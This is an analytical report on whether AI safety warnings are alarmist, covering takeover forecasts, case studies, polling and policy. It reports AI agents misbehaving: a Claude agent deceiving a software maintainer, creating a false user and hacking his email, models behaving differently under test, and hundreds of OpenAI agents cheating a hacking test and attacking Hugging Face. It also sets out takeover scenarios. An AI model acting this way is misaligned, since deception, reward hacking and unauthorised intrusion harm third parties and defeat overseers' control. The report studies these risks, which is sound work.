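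In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano described a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the important decisions. A person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military alone. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He said that if development continues as fast as possible, the chance of a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would slow development, which would lower the risk but still leave it very high.

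He gave several reasons:

- **Training rewards the wrong thing.** Developers train models to get high scores, which is different from training them to help people, and models are learning to cheat the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in *Forbes Australia*, describes his main example, a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the person who maintained the code got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a false user to argue in its favour, and hacked the maintainer's email.
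- **Tests may not reveal the problem.** Christiano said that models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.
- **People may not be able to respond.** An AI system could recruit human allies or set people against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.
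- **There may be little time.** In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview recorded as a private citizen, he gave a 1-in-3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He thought that no single current method had better than even odds of keeping such a system under control.

He told Patel that developers should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence while developers were still building it, leaving them unable to slow down even if they saw it going wrong. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying of the algorithm work, "I think they should stop that right now."

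His numbers fit together reasonably well, though each is a personal judgement. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a 1-in-3 chance of arriving within a year, then a 10% risk of takeover in that year implies about a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence does arrive.

The Claude example shows that an agent can deceive someone who gets in its way. But the agent was still trying to finish its assigned task, and outwitting one software maintainer is much easier than defeating an army. Christiano's argument depends on AI becoming vastly more capable before developers can fix this behaviour, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt that it will.

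Christiano is harder to dismiss than many people who warn of extinction because he long shared one of the sceptics' main premises. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Fortune (2023) had already quoted him as giving a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover that left many or most people dead. By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term.

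Christiano's latest forecast also has a deadline, November 2029. Suppose a listener thinks that his 50% estimate and a sceptic's estimate of practically zero are equally likely to be right. If developers keep going at full speed and there is no AI takeover by that date, the listener should lower the chance that Christiano's estimate was right from one in two to one in three.

### The dispute over tone

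People who want AI to be safer disagree about whether to state the risk of extinction bluntly or concentrate on nearer, measurable harms.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues bluntly that avoiding extinction means halting the race to superintelligence, which would require all the relevant companies and governments to cooperate. Governments would be unlikely to agree to anything so drastic to prevent bias in hiring software, so advocates of a halt have to explain the danger they actually fear. Coxon's post suggests that softer language also gives the public a milder view than insiders express to one another.

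Kasirzadeh argues for focusing on measurable harms. Legislators can write rules for failures they can observe without deciding whether superintelligence is coming. Security engineers and ethics specialists would have their expertise recognised, and companies could meet measurable standards instead of making vague promises to prevent catastrophe. People who disagree about the chance of extinction can still agree that a financial model should resist manipulation.

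Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see three possible harms in treating AI safety as mainly about extinction. It may exclude researchers who come to safety for other reasons, lead the public to think safety is only about extreme scenarios, and create resistance among people who don't believe the forecasts. That resistance matters most for businesses, but their review counted papers and did not measure whether anyone had reacted this way.

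Kasirzadeh also answers two objections from people who favor blunt warnings. One is that talk of extinction focuses attention and funding. She accepts that focus is valuable, but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other research or damages public trust. Even Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* says that discussing rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to safety, though it warns that using such an emotive issue may backfire.

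The other objection is that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, and that aircraft inspections became strict through decades of learning from failures. This is a good answer if people have decades to learn from AI's failures and can survive them, but not if Christiano is right about the next three years. The argument about tone is therefore partly about how large the risk is. Someone who shares Christiano's estimate could not honestly talk only about measurable harms, while someone who puts the risk at a tiny fraction of 1% would mislead people by putting extinction first.

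The split weakens a small movement. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) estimates that civic groups working on AI safety receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding, and finds them divided over whether to focus on immediate harms or extinction. Yet both sides could support some of the same measures, such as the AI version of aviation's confidential near-miss database that Kasirzadeh wants. The case of the Claude agent that hacked a maintainer's email would belong in it, since engineers can study the failure now and it gives Christiano reason to expect worse.

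## What past warnings predicted and what happened

Critics of AI safety often accuse its advocates of having raised false alarms before. Counting how many warnings came true is a poor way to check that accusation, because a warning can be worth giving even if nothing happens afterwards.

### How to score a warning

A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. If a harm would cost *L* and has probability *p*, a precaution that is certain to prevent it saves *pL* on average. The precaution is therefore worth its cost *C* when *p* is above a threshold of *C*/*L*.

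This threshold can be low. Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost the bank $20,000, and a flaw in the refund agent would let thieves take $1 million. The threshold is then 2%. If a reviewer correctly puts the risk at 5%, the bank should accept the delay, even though the launch would probably have gone well without it.

Now suppose the bank's reviewers give 20 such warnings, each about a separate 5% risk. On average, only one of the 20 harms would happen, so about 19 of the warnings would look like false alarms. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 would. But acting on every warning would cost $400,000 and prevent $1 million of losses on average, so the reviewers would be right to give all of them.

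The risk must be higher to justify a precaution that only partly works. If the extra tests catch only half of such flaws, the risk has to be above 4% for the tests to be worth $20,000.

Critics make the good objection that this rule can justify anything if the possible loss is large enough. If the loss is the death of all 8.2 billion people alive, a precaution that causes 1,000 deaths is worthwhile at any risk above about 1 in 8 million, and nobody can estimate a risk that precisely. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising an absurdly large reward. Accelerationists can also use the rule to argue against a precaution, by imagining that it leads to an equally large loss, such as a dictatorship reaching superintelligence first. The objection works well against anyone who combines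 a tiny probability with a huge loss, but is weaker against Hubinger or Christiano, who put the risk at 10% or more, because the argument is then about their evidence for that number.

Past warnings are also hard to judge because a precaution that works removes the evidence that it was needed. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been a myth. The best way to find out is to look at those who took no precautions. Several countries that had prepared much less also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. Without such a comparison, people who give warnings can claim success whenever nothing goes wrong.

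### Five cases

Scoring warnings fairly would mean comparing many forecasts by the same person with what happened, but few warnings about AI include a probability or a date. Readers can usually still check whether the feared ability or behaviour turned out to be real, what drawbacks the precaution had, and what happened to those who did without it. The cases in the table were not randomly sampled and are well known, so the proportion that came true would mean little.

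| Case | Warning | What followed | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI feared that people would use its new model for fake news, impersonation and spam | OpenAI released the full model nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse | Whether the delay prevented anything |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Signatories feared propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control | No leading lab announced the pause, and no catastrophe followed | Whether a pause at that time would have helped |
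| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release | Selected organisations used it to find and fix flaws | How much better it was than earlier models at finding flaws |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Safety researchers had warned for years that AI systems would cheat to get high scores | About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company | Whether it was an early sign of losing control or just bad engineering |
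| PHP flaws, October 2026 | Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs | Emergency patches, and no reports of mass exploitation by late October | Whether the fast response prevented it |

### GPT-2 and the pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in plausible English. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Some researchers accused OpenAI of hype at the time, and critics still cite the episode as the original false alarm about language models.

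As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2 itself, but it was right about where the technology was going, since people now use much better models to write spam and propaganda. Delaying the full model's release did little harm, because researchers could study the smaller versions in the meantime, so even a small risk would have justified the delay if it worked. It probably didn't work very well, because holding back a model only helps until competitors catch up. In August 2019 two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which had taken about $50,000 worth of computing.

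The pause letter is harder to judge because it gave no probabilities or dates for the harms it described. The six-month pause its signatories requested would have ended in September 2023. No disaster had occurred by then, but they had not predicted one that soon. They also said that not even the developers could reliably control their models, and the events of 2026 support that claim.

The letter could have been right about the danger and still have proposed the wrong precaution. Amodei argues that researchers would have learned little from the models of 2023. If he is right, the pause would have prevented only a small part of the harm, and its threshold under the rule would be much higher than the size of the danger suggests.

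### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits.

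Some experts were suspicious straight away. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", since outsiders could not evaluate the model and it wasn't clear what part humans had played. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made an explainer about the model that critics found too alarmist. He replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

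The UK AI Security Institute was one of the first outside bodies to test Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a "step up" from earlier frontier models, including a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reported for the technology news site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model would be effective against well-defended systems.

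The most thorough answer came in June from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw. Anthropic had mentioned the two skills together.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Sceptics had argued that the two models were about equally good and that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some had been looking at tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger.

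The evidence that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than earlier tools is mixed. In 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

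Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", which seems fair. Anthropic was right about half of its claim, but the other half remains unproven. The restriction was also fairly short. Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone in June, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Attackers didn't have unrestricted access in April, so nobody can say how much damage they would have done with it.

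### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI asked two outside groups to investigate the July attack: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their three investigators, who took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

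*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written by one of the three, summarises the findings. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, each in a separate sandbox. About 1,200 of them set up and used an unauthorised message board, where they helped one another cheat. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 agents joined it. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) notes that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

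The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system. Safety researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others, called it "reward hacking", meaning that a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later it happened on a large scale, which makes the attack the clearest case in the table of a warning that came true.

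The attack is weaker evidence for warnings of a takeover. The agents were trying to get a good score, not power, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But hundreds of agents cooperated for days on something nobody had asked for, as people who worry about a takeover expect AIs to do. The investigation doesn't show whether LeCun is right that better sandboxes would have prevented all of this, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. It also covered only 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using such message boards in training since May.

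Anthropic had this problem too. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Human error was therefore partly to blame, which fits LeCun's view. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed one of the four cases. It then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious. Such failures therefore seem rare, though a company's first count of them may be too low.

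### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before websites could install the fixes, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

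Five days later there were still no reports of mass exploitation. Sceptics could call this a false alarm, but it could also mean that the emergency response worked. This time there is a useful comparison, because a researcher had put unprotected decoy servers online. Attackers broke into these, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), so the danger to unpatched websites was real. The decoys don't show how many ordinary websites attackers would have reached without the emergency response, and five days is a short time to judge by.

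The case is also hard to count as evidence for only one side. The researchers used AI to find the flaws, so AI helped defenders first.

### The sceptics' record

Reassurances are also forecasts, and a wrong one can do harm if people rely on it. Krishnan's August 2025 claim that imminent AGI had been disproved was poorly supported at the time and looks worse now.

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

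Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts growth in an index of benchmark scores since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

These numbers are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the material could help other developers, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

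METR's independence is also open to question. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not audit it. The concern is reasonable, but it's hard to know which way the ties would bias METR, since many of those employees are themselves worried about AI.

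METR did not find that AGI had arrived, and Krishnan may yet be right that it is a long way off. But he was wrong to say the matter was settled. Sacks did better, because he had added that the race could change, and METR's findings don't show that one company has left all the others behind. METR thinks the lower figure for all developers may only mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

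Many people who worry about AI were also surprised, because they had expected slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The *AI 2027* forecasters, whose April 2025 scenario describes AI taking over AI research, made a similar mistake. As recently as August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. After METR's assessment put the acceleration five months ahead of their scenario, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all moved the likely date to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

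So these forecasters were not exaggerating the pace in the summer of 2026. They may be exaggerating it now, since they changed their minds quickly based on one uncertain estimate. Their new forecast gives a date of the end of 2027. If no such system exists by then and developers haven't deliberately slowed down, the failed forecast should count against them.

### A low risk that depends on weak models

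METR has also given the sceptics some support. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July was probably low. If they are right, any warnings that summer of an imminent takeover by Anthropic's models were probably wrong.

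In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

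A risk that is low for this reason may not stay low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which a company meets when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed this second threshold. Shortly before that, in early November, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said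 it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### Near-term harm and extinction

People who warned about near-term harm have a better record than the word "alarmist" suggests. They correctly predicted that AI systems would cheat to get high scores, break into computers and become much better at exploiting software. They were less reliable about timing and severity. GPT-2 did little harm, and no deaths have been reported from any of the five cases.

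Reviewers at a company like the bank can now cite these incidents, instead of relying on thought experiments, to argue that an agent might do something nobody authorised. But the agents were taking hacking tests, and Anthropic's ran without the safeguards it puts on released models, so the incidents don't show how likely this is at the bank. The bank has to estimate that risk from its own tests.

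The record is much less informative about extinction. Nobody would be left to record a correct warning of extinction, so every such warning on record has either proved wrong or could still come true. Smaller incidents might help people judge the risk, but only with a theory of how they lead to larger ones, and the sides disagree about that theory. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute.

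The years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence. Suppose AI has been able to cause one for three years, with the same chance each year. Three years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above 63%, because a 63% risk would leave a 5% chance of getting through all three (0.37³). The assumption that the risk stays the same is also doubtful. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that the risk is low mainly because models have limited abilities, it will rise as models improve, unless safeguards and alignment training improve too.

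## How widely the unfavourable view is held

The belief that AI safety advocates are alarmist is strongest among technology investors, some AI executives and parts of the Trump administration. Most of the American public thinks AI is developing too fast, and many senior executives say they would accept delays in return for more control. The evidence is indirect because pollsters usually ask about AI itself and seldom about the people who warn of its dangers.

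### The public

In late September 2026, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults through their joint centre, AP-NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, while only 8% gave the accelerationist answer, that it was too slow. Democrats were more worried about the pace than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans also said it was too fast.

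Most Americans seem to have been uneasy about AI well before Coxon's post and the attack on Hugging Face in the summer. The Pew Research Center asked a very similar question in February, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result as the later poll. In May, YouGov put the share who thought AI was moving too fast at 71%, though different pollsters' figures are only roughly comparable.

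People gave similar answers when the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about regulation, and when Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Question | Pollster and dates (2026) | Adults | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is AI advancing? | Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
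| How much has the government done to regulate AI? | Annenberg, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 | 65% too little |
| Does the increased use of AI make you more excited or more concerned? | Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| How fast is AI developing? | AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain these answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that even heavy users of AI were more likely to expect it to have a negative effect on the country (34%) than a positive one (23%). Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30, who use AI more than older adults, were also the most likely to expect it to harm society.

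Opinion does change, though. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after a series of warnings in a single week.

A survey of 1,928 British adults in late 2025 found that 89% agreed that companies should hold back AI products until somebody has shown them to be safe, even at the price of slower progress. The figure comes from *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), written by the associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that argues for stronger regulation of AI.

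That number depends heavily on the wording. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and few would want to defend selling products that nobody has shown to be safe. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, reports a survey that made people choose between two attractive options. In it, 43% of Britons wanted AI to move responsibly at the expense of speed, and 39% wanted it to move fast to stay at the frontier.

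The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. In Parker's survey, 38% agreed that Britain should keep up with other countries even if this meant lighter rules. So perhaps two in five Britons are persuaded by the argument about international competition, and many of the same people would also like proof that a product is safe before it goes on sale. In his Paris speech, Vance treated these as opposing positions, but a voter can hold both.

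### Wanting caution without trusting the people who call for it

A person can want AI to slow down and still have a low opinion of those who campaign for a slowdown. Karpf, for example, wants to slow the industry but regards its best-known critics in the Rationalist community as ideologues.

The public also has reasons for caution unrelated to extinction. In Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a truck driver from Minnesota says his main concern is the loss of jobs, including his own, and imagines self-driving trucks running day and night. In Pew's February survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Someone with either worry could say AI is developing too fast and still consider Yudkowsky's warnings nonsense.

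One AP-NORC question comes closer to what safety advocates say. About 8 in 10 adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. This is good evidence that the advocates' goal is popular, but weaker evidence that people believe their forecasts, because someone can think human control is very important without thinking humans are likely to lose it.

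A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025) came closest to measuring opinion of the advocates themselves. One in five Americans surveyed trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, so it had an interest in the answer. The category of AI researchers at nonprofits is also broad, covering people who test chatbots for bias as well as people who expect extinction. A better question would be whether those who warn that AI could cause extinction exaggerate the danger, describe it fairly or understate it.

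The answer to that question may be mixed. Many of the best-known warnings come from inside AI companies, and about six in ten of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Those respondents might take a warning from Amodei as an honest admission or as a sales pitch. Other warnings come from scientists such as Hinton and Bengio. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that opinion on AI was not polarised, but that supporters of different parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

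People who test political messages seem to think that warnings of an AI takeover need careful introduction. Engagious (2026) studied reactions to messages about AI risk and found an argument for safety guardrails that worked with men and women across ideologies. The argument starts with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moves to the attack on Hugging Face, catastrophes caused by people using AI, and finally AI threatening humans by itself. This is advice about persuasion, so it doesn't measure how many people would reject the takeover warning if they heard it first.

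### Executives

Business leaders' answers about speed depend on who they are and what the pollster asks. The accounting and consulting firm EY published two American surveys in 2026 that seem to contradict each other.

In March, EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reported that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive AI vetting. Quinn's *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?* adds that the sample was 500 technology leaders and that only half of their firms gave ethics and governance leaders the authority to halt unsafe projects. In December, EY's *C-suites Prioritize AI Trust and Data Control Over Deployment Speed* (2026) reported that senior leaders would willingly accept slower rollouts and higher overheads to secure their companies' data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single vendor.

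The attack on Hugging Face happened between the two surveys and may have changed some minds. But the March survey covered only technology companies, which have more to gain from being first. Respondents also had to choose between speed and "exhaustive" vetting, which hardly anyone wants. The bank's product manager could prefer a quick launch to exhaustive vetting and still agree to two more weeks of impostor tests.

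Executives outside the technology sector had shown concern about control before 2026. Tech Brew's *Trust is the biggest obstacle to adopting AI agents, EY finds* (2025) describes an April 2025 survey of 500 senior business leaders, in which trust and safety were the biggest barriers to using agents. Their worries included cybersecurity, data privacy and a lack of regulation. The last of these suggests that some business leaders want government involvement.

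Views also seem to vary with seniority. According to Euronews (2025), EY found that one in five chief executives thought their company had AI risk under control, compared with a third of their senior colleagues. Chief executives may therefore be more sympathetic to governance staff than the managers between them are, although EY did not ask about those staff.

Finance chiefs also have practical worries. In a survey from the second quarter of 2026, Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* found that they were most concerned about cost uncertainty, transparency and managing risks, none of which requires an opinion on superintelligence.

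EY and Deloitte both sell advice on AI governance, so they benefit when executives read that their peers want more control. They benefit just as much from reports that oversight has fallen behind, so a reader can't use their commercial interest to decide which of EY's two findings to doubt. A bigger weakness is that executives who accept a delay in a survey don't have to delay anything. They may feel differently when a particular product is due to launch at the start of the quarter.

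Judging by these surveys, the reputation for being over-cautious is probably more common inside technology companies than the reputation for being doomsday-minded is among the public, though neither EY nor Deloitte asked about this directly. Executives say they are concerned about data and control, and there is little sign that they regard caution in general as alarmist. But if 85% of technology leaders put speed before thorough vetting, a reviewer at a technology company may well have colleagues who find the reviews excessive.

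### Governments and the word "safety"

Governments moved away from the word "safety" in 2025, while public concern remained high. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the change through the G7, a group of seven large democracies. In 2023 the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which covered testing for biological threats and the risk of models copying themselves. Its June 2025 statement on AI and prosperity did not contain the word "safety" and dealt mainly with economic growth, energy and helping small businesses adopt AI.

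Two governments also renamed the institutes they had founded to test advanced models. After the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

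An institute may still worry about AI's dangers after changing its name. Under its new name, the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills and ran the test in which a Claude agent deceived a software maintainer. It gave up some of its work on social harms but kept studying the dangerous abilities that worry safety advocates most.

Governments changed their language partly for reasons other than a belief that the warnings were false. Kraus also cites competition with China, lobbying and the commercial success of AI. France changed its position before Trump's election. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose AI models, a few months after the French startup Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former French digital minister, warned that high compliance costs could kill the company. A government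 could want to protect its only leading AI company even if it found the extinction warnings plausible.

American conservatives also objected that "AI safety" could be a polite name for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he saw as censorship about race and gender under President Biden. Cruz also called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's resignation. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about rules on bias and the second is about machines that people can't control. But a company that hears only the first may conclude that conservatives reject AI safety altogether.

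The retreat was also incomplete. Republican-led Texas and Utah passed AI laws, and the British government continued to support an international scientific report on AI safety. Kraus considers such efforts "increasingly the exception".

In Britain this left the government well behind public opinion. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but had not proposed a bill by December 2025. In Parker's survey, 84% of people were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

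### Trump and the midterms

By the autumn of 2026 the harshest version of the unfavourable view had reached Donald Trump, though he softened it within weeks. On 14 September, less than a week after Coxon's resignation, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

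By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He had stopped dismissing the danger in public, but his main objection to slowing down was still competition with China.

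Public opinion gave him a reason to soften his tone. Ortutay and Sanders report that in late September, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. The Democrats had gained little from this, since Labow found that 23% of adults trusted them more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

Both sides of the argument about AI safety also tried to influence the midterm elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Critics who think that safety advocacy serves the AI companies can reasonably cite that donation, but other AI investors and executives funded the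 opposing campaign.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly in November and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results suggest that candidates could support AI safety laws without losing many votes, even when some of the industry's richest investors were spending money to stop them. They don't show that voters turned against accelerationists, because the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and a campaign group's record depends partly on which candidates it chose to support.

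## Whether internal AI reviews slow companies down

Executives say in polls that they would accept slower rollouts in return for more control, and surveys from 2026 suggest that governance already delays some AI projects at nearly every large company. The surveys don't show how long the delays last or whether the delays improve the projects. They also suggest that companies adopt AI faster than they can oversee it, so reviews may slow only the teams that follow the rules.

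### The 2026 surveys

OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, conducted a survey with Sapio Research. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that almost everyone surveyed had seen governance requirements slow or complicate an AI initiative in the past year.

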